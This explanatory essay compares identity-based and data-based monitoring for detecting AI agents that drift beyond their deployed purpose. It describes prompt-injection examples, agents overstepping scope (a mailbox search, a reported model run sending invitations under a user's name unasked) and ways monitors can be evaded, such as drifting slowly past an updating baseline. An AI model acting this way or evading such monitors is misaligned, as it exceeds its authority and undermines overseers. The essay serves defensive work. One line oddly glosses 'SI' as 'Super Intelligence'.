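# Detecting when an autonomous agent departs from its purpose: monitoring identity or monitoring data

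## Purpose, drift and what a monitor can record

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps by calling tools. It may query a database, search a mailbox, edit a file or send a message, each of which requires credentials from a person or an organisation. These credentials often grant more access than any one task requires, so an agent can do things that its permissions allow but that nobody deployed it to do. To detect this, an organisation records what its agents do and runs a monitor, a program that checks the record and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Security researchers disagree about whether the monitor should track who is acting or what happens to the data.

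*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. A user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record, which is enough to write the email, but it also queries private history in the company's customer database and then searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Every call succeeds because the agent's credentials are valid for each of them. No intruder or stolen password is involved, and a filter for malicious text would find none.

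### Intended purpose and drift

To say that this agent did something wrong, one needs an account of what it was for. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. According to the same clause, the purpose is specified in the instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. So a purpose in the Act's sense is written down and includes limits as well as a task. The 2026 amendments left the wording unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

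The definition doesn't suit some agents well because it ties the purpose to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that buys an agent, which the Act calls a deployer, may well want the agent to do less than the vendor advertised. For example, a vendor might sell an assistant for customer correspondence, and the buyer might forbid it to open managers' mail. An agent that opens this mail violates the buyer's purpose even though it stays within the vendor's. A monitor inside the buyer's company has to use the buyer's purpose. From here on, intended purpose therefore means the work for which an organisation deployed an agent and the limits it set on how the agent may do that work.

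Drift is behaviour that falls outside an agent's intended purpose, whatever caused it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper that also gives a formal definition, treats a request that tries to push an agent out of its role as only an attempt. If the agent refuses, no drift has occurred. The paper also notes that an authorised tool call can be drift if the agent makes it for a purpose its organisation never had in mind. The same act can be drift for one agent and ordinary work for another. A security-analysis agent may take apart a piece of malicious text because that is its job, but a travel-planning agent that follows the instructions in the same text has drifted.

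In the email case, nobody told the agent to stay out of the manager's mailbox. Cao and colleagues count the search as a violation because they judge what an agent may do by unwritten professional norms as well as the rules of the environment. Most people would probably agree about the mailbox. The customer history is harder to judge, since many sales staff would look through it before writing to a client and nobody would object. Whether that query was drift depends on what this company wanted from this agent, which no one can tell from the query alone.

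### Three causes

The mailbox search could have come about in at least three ways, and the response to each is different.

The first is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a page of product reviews. Somebody has hidden a line on the page with a claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and an instruction to call the agent's payment tool. In another example, the agent searches for an email whose body contains a claim that the search failed and a request to delete a project folder. The contact record in the email case might also contain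 such a line, in a notes field that an outsider can fill in.

The user may also cause the drift. Someone with access to the email agent could ask it what the manager has been writing about next year's bonuses, which has nothing to do with customers. Copty and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately put an agent to another use from people who ask for something out of scope in good faith, often because they do not know where the scope ends. If the agent complies, it has drifted in both cases, though the company would want to respond differently to each user. The AI Act has a related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Interaction with other AI systems matters once agents begin to give each other work.

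In Cao and colleagues' account, the agent oversteps while pursuing its own task. Nobody wants it to search the mailbox, but it does so because more context might make a better email. Another of their cases shows that something ordinary can prompt an agent to overstep. A user asks for a scheduling poll, a link to share with her team, and the winning time once four people have voted. One of the tools returns data that includes a field marking a calendar invitation as recommended. In one run, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task but also sent invitations to the voters under the user's name, without asking her. Its final message listed the invitations among the things it had done.

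Cao and colleagues distinguish such fields from prompt injection because the fields contain no instruction. This distinction is thin, since their rules for building test cases allowed evaluative words such as "recommended" but excluded imperative verbs. Part of the difference between an injected command and the agent's own initiative is therefore grammatical. A better reason to separate the two is that an injection has an author with a plan, who can adapt when the defence improves, while a metadata field has no such author, at least outside a test.

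### Drift and poor work

An agent that misspells the customer's name has done its job badly but stayed within its purpose. The agent that searched the mailbox may well have written a better email, so it could perform better under the AI Act, which defines performance as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

Cao and colleagues present two runs in which the agent delivers the report that the user asked for. In one, it also opens confidential board minutes, adds fourth-quarter budget plans to the summary and emails the expanded version. A reviewer who checked only whether the requested report had arrived would pass both runs. Quality control and drift detection therefore need separate tests, and a company can learn little about drift from whether customers are happy with its agents.

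Engineers also speak of "model drift", by which they mean a slow change in the conditions under which a model works. For example, users begin to ask different things, or somebody refreshes the search index or changes a setting. Zhang and colleagues list model drift as one of fourteen kinds of threat to applications built on language models, separately from prompt injection and misuse. It can make the output worse without the agent taking any action outside its purpose. It can also lead to drift in the sense used here, but the two are different events, so a fall in accuracy is not evidence that an agent has been doing something outside its purpose, such as reading other people's mail.

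### What a log line contains

When the agent calls a tool, the system that hosts the tool usually writes a line to a log. These lines contain most of the information a monitor can use, and each has three main parts: a subject, an action, and the object acted on. Reduced to these parts, the log of the email case might look like this.

| Subject | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|
| email agent, for user A | read | contact record |
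| email agent, for user A | query | private customer history |
| email agent, for user A | search | mailbox of manager B |
| email agent, for user A | write | draft email |

This format dates back at least to 1987, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, from which much of the later work on detecting computer misuse descends. Her audit record had fields for the subject, the action, the object, error conditions, the resources used and the time. Her system used these records to build profiles of how a given subject normally behaves towards a given object, and it treated a marked departure from the profile as a possible intrusion. Both sides of the present dispute would keep the subject and object fields, but they disagree about which should organise the search. Sorting the records by subject shows what one agent usually touches and when it touched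 something new, while sorting them by object shows the history of, say, one mailbox and everyone who has been in it.

Denning had people at terminals in mind, and the subject and object columns record too little when a software agent is acting. The subject is no longer one party. User A made a request, the agent decided to search, and the credentials may belong to either, so a log that gives only "user A" attributes to her a search she never requested. After the agent reads the mailbox, a language model processes the text and may reword it in the draft, but the object column's entry for the draft doesn't show where its sentences came from. The log also has no column for what the agent was supposed to be doing.

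Each of these gaps has its advocates:

- On the identity-based view, a monitor should organise detection around who acts (the user, the agent, its credentials and its past behaviour), because the mailbox search stands out once one knows whose agent made it and what that agent normally does.
- On the data-based view, a monitor should follow the data itself, from where it came, through whatever the agent combined it with or turned it into, to where it went, because the harm occurs when the manager's words reach a customer, whoever carried them.
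- On the purpose-based view, a monitor should compare each action with a written statement of what the agent is for, because without one neither the history of the agent nor the path of the data shows whether the search was wrong.

### Missed detections, false alarms and base rates

Any of these monitors can fail to detect an agent's drift, which is a missed detection, or raise an alarm over an agent that did nothing wrong, which is a false alarm. A stricter setting reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. How bad a given number of false alarms is depends on the base rate, or how common drift is, which has nothing to do with the quality of the monitor.

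Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and drift in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the drifting runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9 drifting runs and about 100 harmless ones. Analysts would have about 109 alarms to review each day, of which about 8% would be correct.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With $D$ for a run that drifts and $A$ for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is right is

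$$P(D \mid A) = \frac{P(D)\,P(A \mid D)}{P(D)\,P(A \mid D) + P(\neg D)\,P(A \mid \neg D)} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

The harmless runs outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so the second term in the denominator swamps the first. It follows that a better detection rate hardly helps, while a lower false alarm rate helps a great deal:

| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
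|---|---|---|---|
| catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked this out for ordinary computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, including about ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. He also wanted such systems to catch insiders who abuse legitimate privileges, the closest human equivalent of the email agent.

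He was also concerned about the person who reads the alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. They suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. If that carries over to agents, analysts would stop checking the 8% monitor's alarms and miss the 9 real ones among them.

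It therefore makes sense to start from the analysts' alert budget, which is the number of false alarms they have time to examine each day. With a budget of 20, the monitor in the example may wrongly flag no more than 0.2% of harmless runs, and if it still catches 9 of the 10, about 31% of its alarms will be right. A false alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the monitor counts. If it scores single tool calls instead of whole runs, and an average run has 20 calls, a false alarm rate of 1% produces around 2,000 false alarms a day from the same runs.

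The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is invented. Cao and colleagues measured far higher rates of drift, but their benchmark puts a tempting shortcut into every task, and they say it does not estimate how common drift is in ordinary deployments. The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate. If one run in ten drifted, the original monitor would raise 900 real alarms and 90 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be right, though the company would then have good reason to switch off its agents.

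## The case for monitoring identity

Every line in the log of the email case names an actor, and on the identity-based view a monitor should start with that actor. A company that wants to stop an action, or hold somebody to account for it, has to find whoever took it. The company can suspend an agent or withdraw its access, which it cannot do to a piece of text. An agent also has no authority of its own. The agent in the email case could open the contact record only because a person or an organisation allowed it to, so a record of who gave each permission also shows who is responsible for the result.

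The most prominent supporter is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not sell identity products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. They want companies to tell agents apart from people, control what each agent may do, link it to a particular user and log its actions under its own identity. They also want to track the sources of an agent's prompts and input data, which is a form of data monitoring, so they do not treat identity as sufficient.

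The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The work is still at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and plans to follow it with a draft project description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the centre's current term for AI.

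Other supporters do sell identity products. SpruceID builds identity wallets, which are programs for storing digital credentials. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), it recommends that agents carry their permissions in such a wallet and that companies monitor agents continuously, much as they look for intruders. Pindrop, a security company that works on fraud and authentication in call centres, wants systems to check that a real human authorised an agent's action. Both companies may be right, but a vendor's recommendation is weak evidence that its kind of product detects drift.

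### Who acted for whom

Today's logs often lack the information to answer this question because of how agents get their access. Many online services use a standard called OAuth 2.0. The user agrees once, for example to let an app read their calendar, and the app receives a token, a piece of data that it sends with each request. According to *AI Identity* (2026), this design assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes in a single step from one client to one service. But agents often act long after the user has left, and they call several services in a chain.

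Companies tend to let an agent reuse the user's own token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the user, or they give it a static key that gives access to a whole service and may not identify anyone. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo say people already commonly give agents personal and company credentials. They want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

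The most detailed design comes from academic researchers. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out what an outside service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it permission for the action. The user first logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who people are, and registers the agent there. The design then uses three tokens:

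- The user's ID token holds information about the person and is the same kind that ordinary logins use.
- The agent's ID token holds a unique identifier and may also describe what the agent can and cannot do.
- The delegation token connects the two. The user signs it, and it contains references to both ID tokens, the limits on the agent's authority, and conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. It may also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for audit records.

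A service that receives a request checks the signature and both references before granting access. Each running instance also needs its own identity, because a company may run fifty copies of the email agent at once and want to stop only one. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE for this, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software. The delegation record behind the email case might then look like this.

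| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | user A |
| Agent | email agent |
| Running instance | number 31, started at 09:14 |
| Goal | draft a follow-up email to one customer |
| Scope | read contact records, query customer database, search mail, write drafts |
| Expiry | 09:44 |
| Signature | user A |

The log can now show that the email agent searched the mailbox on user A's behalf. Before, it showed only that "user A" had searched it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends making the same distinction in the access token, with one field for the delegating user and another for the acting agent.

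Delegation becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that agents can create new actors in the middle of a session, so nobody can draw up the full list of actors in advance. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, would require a service to validate the whole chain of delegations. No link may carry more authority than the one before it. If $S_0$ is what the user may do and $S_k$ is the scope of the $k$-th agent in the chain, then

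$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq S_n$$

If the email agent can read contact records and asks a second agent to find a phone number, the second agent can receive at most read access to those records. If the second agent does something odd, an investigator can trace the chain of requests back to the person who started it.

Identity monitoring depends on credentials being hard to copy. A static key works for anyone who has it, so a thief's requests appear in the log as the agent's. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens and proof of possession, which requires the caller to show that it also holds a secret cryptographic key. Without such measures, the log's subject column may contain the wrong name, and any monitoring that relies on that column will repeat the error.

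### Baseline, score and withdrawal

A delegation record shows whom an agent acted for, but not whether the agent behaved unusually. To detect unusual behavior, the monitor needs a baseline for the agent, like Denning's profiles of people at terminals. It builds this baseline by recording for some time which tools the agent calls, which systems it reaches, how much it reads or sends, and which people and other agents it deals with. It then scores new activity for novelty (something the agent has not done before) and excess (more of something than usual).

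One way to compare an agent's recent mix of tools with its usual one is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, uses. If $p_i$ is the usual share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $q_i$ is the recent share, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common. Suppose half of the email agent's calls usually read contact records and half write drafts. If it starts searching mailboxes in one call out of ten and still divides the rest evenly, the divergence is only about 0.05, because nine-tenths of its work looks the same. Such a measure is therefore better at detecting a broad change in an agent's work than a single bad act. To catch the first mailbox search, a monitor needs a separate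 rule that fires whenever an agent accesses a mailbox for the first time.

Excess is easier to score. Fernandez measures how far a quantity lies from its mean, divides this by two standard deviations and caps the result at 1. Fernandez uses this score for the number of steps in a delegation chain, but it would work for volumes too. If an agent reads a mean of 20 records a day with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 25 records scores 0.5, and a day with 30 or more records scores 1.

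When the score crosses a threshold, the company can withdraw the agent's credential. This is the strongest practical argument for monitoring identity, since the record that triggered the alarm also shows which credential to withdraw. In South and colleagues' design, a service can check whether a delegation token is still valid, so user A could cancel instance 31 without locking herself out of her own account, which she could not do if the agent used her login. However, withdrawing the credential does not undo what the agent has already done. By the time a monitor reacts to the mailbox search, the manager's messages may be in the draft.

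### Behavioural twins

All of this assumes that a company knows which agents it has. But employees also install agents without telling anyone, or write their own in a few dozen lines of code, and these agents have no delegation record. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested in November 2026 whether a program on a Windows computer could find such agents. They use "identity" to mean which software is running and which remote service it contacts, rather than the person or the credential.

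They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands on the computer between messages. Now replace the model with some other online service, such as an index of software packages, and leave the rest of the program as it was. The result is an ordinary automation script, which they call the agent's behavioural twin. In their notation, each program $p$ has behaviour $\beta(p)$ and identity $\iota(p)$, and for twins $a$ and $b$

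$$\beta(a)=\beta(b),\qquad \iota(a)\neq\iota(b)$$

A detector that uses only $\beta$ must give both programs the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. This is trivially true, as the paper acknowledges. The important question is how often ordinary software comes close to being a twin, and the paper introduces a test to measure this.

Canale and Soulis tested 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, 3 of which were twins of agents in the set. They also included 3 pieces of AI software that were not agents, which they counted separately. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to the computer. Each program had 8 seconds to settle and was then observed for 24 seconds, and the full test was run five times on one laptop with ordinary user rights. Canale and Soulis compared two simple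 behavioural rules with their own program, Agent Detector. The stricter rule flagged any interpreter, a program that runs scripts, if it had an open connection on the port for encrypted web traffic and had started a command shell. The broader rule flagged any program that met those two conditions. Agent Detector also checked whether the remote service was a known provider of language models and looked for other signs, such as configuration settings.

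| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and also the routine installation of a software package. Agent Detector had a perfect score, but the table counts an agent as detected if the program found it in most of the five runs, and it found two of the agents in only three. In another five runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing its errors on this same test, so five of the 21 cases were no longer a fair trial. Zero false alarms in nine cases is also statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around a third.

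The timing also favoured the detector, because its scans came seconds after each agent started. For several model providers, it can recognise a connection only while the name that the program looked up is still in Windows' cache. In a separate experiment with four such providers, it could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although every agent was still connected. In normal use it scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, one that exited after five seconds, before the scan, and one inside a virtual machine.

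Identity records can mislead even when they are correct. In the first run of the experiment, Agent Detector attributed one test program to the AI coding agent that was running the experiment. This was literally correct, since the coding agent had started the program, but it was useless for the experiment. Canale and Soulis had to launch each test through a separate program to break the link. An investigator reading a chain of delegation could be similarly unsure which ancestor matters.

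Canale and Soulis make a good case against the two crude rules and a weaker one against behavioural detection in general. They concede that a richer detector could use the timing of a model's responses, which they did not test. Their results also do not show that monitoring identity can detect drift, because they looked for agents that nobody had approved, whereas the email agent is approved and contacts only services it is supposed to use.

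### Valid credentials and purpose

The twin argument can also be used against identity-based monitoring. Suppose user A runs the email agent twice, and in both runs it searches the manager's mailbox. In the first run, the manager had asked user A to take some background from her messages; in the second, nobody had. The user, agent, credentials and calls are the same in both runs, so a monitor that checks only these must classify both the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

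Supporters of monitoring identity can reply that the delegation was too broad. If user A's token had covered only contact records and drafts, the mailbox search would have failed, and the monitor could have reported the refused request. South and colleagues propose a practical way to write narrower tokens. The user describes the limits in ordinary language, for instance that the agent may use one project's folders but no financial ones. A language model turns this description into formal rules, which the user checks before they take effect. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an agent that follows an injected instruction still can't open the forbidden folders.

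This works well for resources, which a company can list, but less well for tasks. South and colleagues concede that formal permission languages work poorly for open-ended tasks and that natural-language rules are too imprecise to rely on alone. Both approaches have trouble with the private customer history, since the agent may need it for one email but not for the next. The company could make the agent ask permission each time, but people who receive many such requests stop reading them. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one.

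The delegation token can also contain a summary of the agent's goal, which would help to distinguish the two mailbox searches. But a monitor that compares actions with this goal is doing purpose-based monitoring, even if the goal is stored in an identity token. Booth and colleagues leave open how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. So the reply works when the company can say in advance which systems are off limits. Otherwise, it relies on a statement of purpose, which identity alone doesn't supply.

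### Shared accounts and short-lived agents

A baseline also requires each agent to have its own stable identity, and agents often lack one. If six agents use the same service account, the monitor builds a single baseline from all their work, and almost anything one of them does will be normal for the group. An email agent can search the company's payroll without looking unusual if a payroll agent uses the same account. Agents that run under an employee's local account have the same problem, because the employee's own work becomes part of the baseline.

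Fisher and Galluzzo propose giving each agent its own identity, and giving short-lived agents short-lived credentials. This solves the problem of attribution but makes the baseline harder to build. An instance that makes 20 calls and disappears leaves too little history for a method such as Fernandez's, which uses 50 actions to build its baseline.

A company could instead keep one baseline for each type of agent and compare each instance with all earlier copies. An instance's first mailbox search would stand out if none of its predecessors had searched one. This is probably the best available answer, but it requires the copies to do similar work. A general-purpose assistant might draft emails for one user and reconcile invoices for another, and its combined baseline would be nearly as broad as a shared account's. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or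 depend on the task. If it depended on the task, the monitor could keep a separate baseline for each kind of work, though each baseline would draw on less data.

### Updating and fixed baselines

Jobs change, so most monitors that learn from behaviour need some way to update what they regard as normal. A common method is to move the baseline a little towards each new observation. If $x_t$ is the number of customer records that an agent reads on day $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the newest day, the baseline becomes

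$$B_t=(1-\lambda)B_{t-1}+\lambda x_t$$

Suppose an agent usually reads 20 records a day and then starts to read one more each day. The monitor gives the newest day a weight of 0.1 and raises an alarm if the agent exceeds its baseline by more than 15. The baseline lags behind the agent, but only by a limited amount. After $t$ days, the gap between the agent and its baseline is

$$x_t-B_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^t\right)=10\,(1-0.9^t)$$

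This never reaches 10, so the alarm never sounds. After 100 days the agent reads 120 records a day, six times as many as at the start, and the monitor classifies this as close to normal. A baseline fixed at 20 would have raised an alarm on day 16. Giving new days less weight would also help, but the agent could avoid detection by drifting more slowly.

In April 2026, Fernandez proposed fixing the baseline when the agent is authorised. The monitor records the mix of tools and the usual depth of delegation over an initial run of actions, and never changes this record. Each later score combines the divergence between the current and original mix of tools (40%), the average risk of the tools in use according to a preset list (35%), and the change in delegation depth (25%). A smoothing step keeps single actions from moving the score too much.

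The proposal includes a proof that ordinary permission checks, which judge each action against fixed rules, cannot do this job. Two runs may pass every check while only one has the overall pattern of behaviour that the company authorised, so no function of the check results can separate them. The proof has the same form as the twin argument and is nearly as trivial, because it assumes that the checks ignore overall patterns and concludes that they cannot recognise one. That assumption still fairly describes many permission systems, which would let an agent access its thousandth customer record as readily as its first.

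Fernandez tested the method mostly on simulated agents with six tools, whose behaviour began to change after step 50. In one scenario, safe tools fell from 75% of calls to 15%, while intermediate-risk tools rose from 20% to 75%. In another, the delegation chain grew from one step to five. The third scenario was a joint shift towards intermediate and risky tools, meant to represent a changed prompt. Fernandez reports detection within 9 to 258 steps of the start of drift, but 258 is the step number at which the alarm came, so the delay was actually 208 steps.

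| Test | Alarm at step | Steps after drift began |
|---|---|---|
| Automated workflow receiving tool-call events | 59 | 9 |
| Scripted agent in an agent framework, mean of six runs | 176 | 126 |
| Simulation, longer delegation chains | 130 | 80 |
| Simulation, different tools | 256 | 206 |
| Simulation, changed prompt | 258 | 208 |
| The same three simulations over 1,000 steps | 336 to 802 | 286 to 752 |

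If an agent makes 20 calls per task, a delay of 206 steps means it completes about ten tasks before anyone learns of the change. That may be acceptable for a gradual shift in how an agent works, but it is far too slow for an agent that copies a mailbox in a single call. Neither the simulations nor the scripted agent used a language model to choose tools, so the tests show that the calculation behaves as designed, but not how real agents drift.

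The margin for error also looks small. In the simulation with different tools, 50 consecutive actions from before the drift scored 0.15, the last 50 actions scored 0.22, and the alarm threshold was 0.20. Part of the 0.15 came from the risk of the tools, and that risk raises an agent's score even if its authorised job requires those tools. With values this close together, one run per scenario cannot establish how often an agent that hasn't drifted would trigger an alarm.

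Fernandez also ran a monitor with an updating baseline on the same simulations. In the scenario with different tools, its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end as the baseline began adjusting to the new behaviour. This decline is the predicted weakness, but the final score was still higher than the fixed baseline's 0.217. The updating monitor also finished with a higher score in the changed-prompt scenario, 0.295 to 0.213. It did worse only when the delegation chain grew, which it did not measure. The two scores use different formulas, so the higher numbers don't prove that the updating monitor was better. But the experiment does not show it missing a drift in tool use that the fixed baseline caught. The 1,000-step results cover only the fixed baseline.

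The arithmetic of slow drift is still a reason to use some kind of fixed reference. The main difficulty with a fixed reference is that a legitimate change of job looks like drift. If the company gives the email agent a calendar tool, somebody has to approve a new baseline, and if approvals become routine, the fixed baseline in effect becomes an updating one. A fixed baseline also preserves whatever the agent did at the beginning, so an email agent that searched managers' mailboxes during its first 50 actions would have those searches in its authorised record. Fernandez acknowledges that the method depends on how well this early sample captures what the company authorised. An agent that deliberately keeps its score low could also evade detection.

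### Profiling the people behind agents

The more closely an agent is tied to a person, the more a record of its activity reveals about that person. User A's email agent works when she works and writes to the people she deals with. Her employer could learn a good deal about her from a baseline of the agent's usual hours, systems and contacts, even on days when neither she nor the agent did anything wrong.

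Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to collect little data. It records which tools are present and active, but doesn't read prompts, conversations or file contents. Yet they admit that hourly findings of an active tool, stored for each user, form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. A full delegation record with a baseline would contain much more information. Pindrop's proposal to verify the person behind each authorisation could add more personal data.

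European law limits what an employer may do with such records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, as Canale and Soulis describe it, the employer needs a legal basis, must collect no more than the purpose requires and must inform its staff. It cannot easily rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. Canale and Soulis advise companies that run a program on every laptop every hour to assume they need a formal assessment of the risks to employees. French law also requires firms with at least fifty employees to consult the works council before introducing a means of monitoring staff, and the French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive.

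Some measures can reduce the loss of privacy. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for an assistant's work and private use, and discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. A bookseller, for example, might learn that an agent may spend £50 but not who sent it. This protects user A from services that would otherwise combine their records about her. But it also hides some of the evidence a monitor needs, because the monitor builds a baseline by connecting an agent's actions across services. Inside a company, the monitor could keep baselines under code numbers and let an analyst look up the person only after an alarm. This would stop analysts from casually browsing people's records, though in a small team the hours of activity and the correspondents might still identify her.

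## The case for monitoring data

A monitor that follows data needs a rule that the manager's messages may not reach a customer, rather than a profile of user A, so it can check the first email an agent ever sends. Much of the harm that companies fear from agents involves such data flows, as when a private message leaves the company or a stranger's text determines who receives a payment. The rule applies equally whether an attacker, the user or the agent, unprompted, put the manager's words into the draft, and whether the agent has its own credentials or shares an account with five others. Because the monitor keeps no baseline, it also works for short-lived agents and those whose normal behavior changes.

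Monitoring data can also help separate the twin runs in which the email agent searches the manager's mailbox, once with her permission and once without. If she records her permission by adding user A to the people who may read those messages, the data differs between the runs. If she only mentions it in the corridor, a data monitor cannot tell the runs apart either.

Some supporters of monitoring data have a commercial interest in it. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues for protection that travels with the data, in an article based on an interview with an executive of Protegrity, which sells data protection. Patel (2026), in *Agent Access Management (AAM)*, a post on the website of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, argues that an identity record describes an agent but cannot show which data is at risk. He wants companies to find and classify their sensitive data, work out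 which people and agents can reach it, and watch how they use it. His proposal includes a good deal of identity monitoring, and the newsletter also wants to keep identity controls. Most of the technical work comes from universities and from Microsoft, which sells data-security software among other products. This work is easier to assess than the vendors' case because it includes exact rules and test results.

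### Labels and the lattice

The central rule is fifty years old. Dorothy Denning, whose 1987 paper is the ancestor of monitoring by profile, had already published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the model to agents. Every piece of data carries a label. The labels have an order, written $\sqsubseteq$, from less to more restrictive, and any two labels have a join, written $\sqcup$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If someone derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

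$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

A sink is a tool with an outside effect, such as sending an email. It also has a label, which states what its recipients may receive, and $z$ may enter the sink only if $\ell_z\sqsubseteq\ell_{\text{sink}}$.

The email case needs three labels. Public text may leave the company, internal text may go to any employee, and confidential text may go only to its owner. Suppose the customer history is internal, the manager's mailbox is confidential, and the contact record is public because the customer already knows what is in it. Anything the agent reads can then raise the label of what it writes next.

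| The agent reads | Label of the source | Label of a draft written afterwards | May go to the customer | May go to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contact record | public | public | yes | yes |
| private customer history | internal | internal | no | yes |
| mailbox of manager B | confidential | confidential | no | no |

Three levels are crude. The contact record isn't really public, because this customer may see it and other customers may not. Costa and colleagues therefore also use labels that list the permitted readers. The join of two such labels is the set of people on both lists, so text derived from sources with reader lists $S_1,\dots,S_n$ may go to a group of recipients $R$ only if

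$$R\subseteq S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_n$$

Suppose user A asks for a draft that uses the contact record, the history and manager B's mailbox. A, B and the customer may read the contact record, A and B may read the history, and only B may read the mailbox. Only B may therefore read the final draft, even though A asked for it. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, so their system would show A the draft anyway. *SPA* (2026), a later design for agents that keep data from one request to the next, also checks what the agent displays.

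These rules apply only when data moves towards a sink, so they do not stop the mailbox search. The search raises no alarm until the agent tries to send the result, and a departure that moves no data never raises one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using labels in addition to least-privilege access control, which would deny the email agent access to the mailbox.

### Over-labelling

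In ordinary software, an analyst can read the code to find out which inputs affect a result, but no code describes how a language model turns what it has read into the next sentence. The cautious solution is to give every output the join of the labels of everything the model has read. Paraphrasing then can't remove a label, because the monitor doesn't rely on matching the wording.

The drawback is over-labelling, which researchers call label creep. Suppose the email agent searches the manager's mailbox, finds nothing useful, and then drafts emails to thirty other customers in the same session. All thirty drafts are now labelled confidential, so the monitor blocks them, although none contains anything from the mailbox.

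The cautious rule is right about most individual inputs. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in code from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs that programs put into a prompt had no visible effect on the output. Most of the damage comes from unnecessary labels accumulating, because an agent passes each one on to everything it does later.

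A company can limit this by dividing the work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents. Some calls returned sensitive data, and any agent that touched it was permanently labelled sensitive. The researchers counted a call as labelled if it returned sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label. When agents had to pass messages through others, the label spread to agents that had no use for the data. With four sensitive calls, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher when agents were connected through a central hub than when they had exactly the connections the task needed. It was about 3 points higher in a ring, and no higher when every agent could talk to every other.

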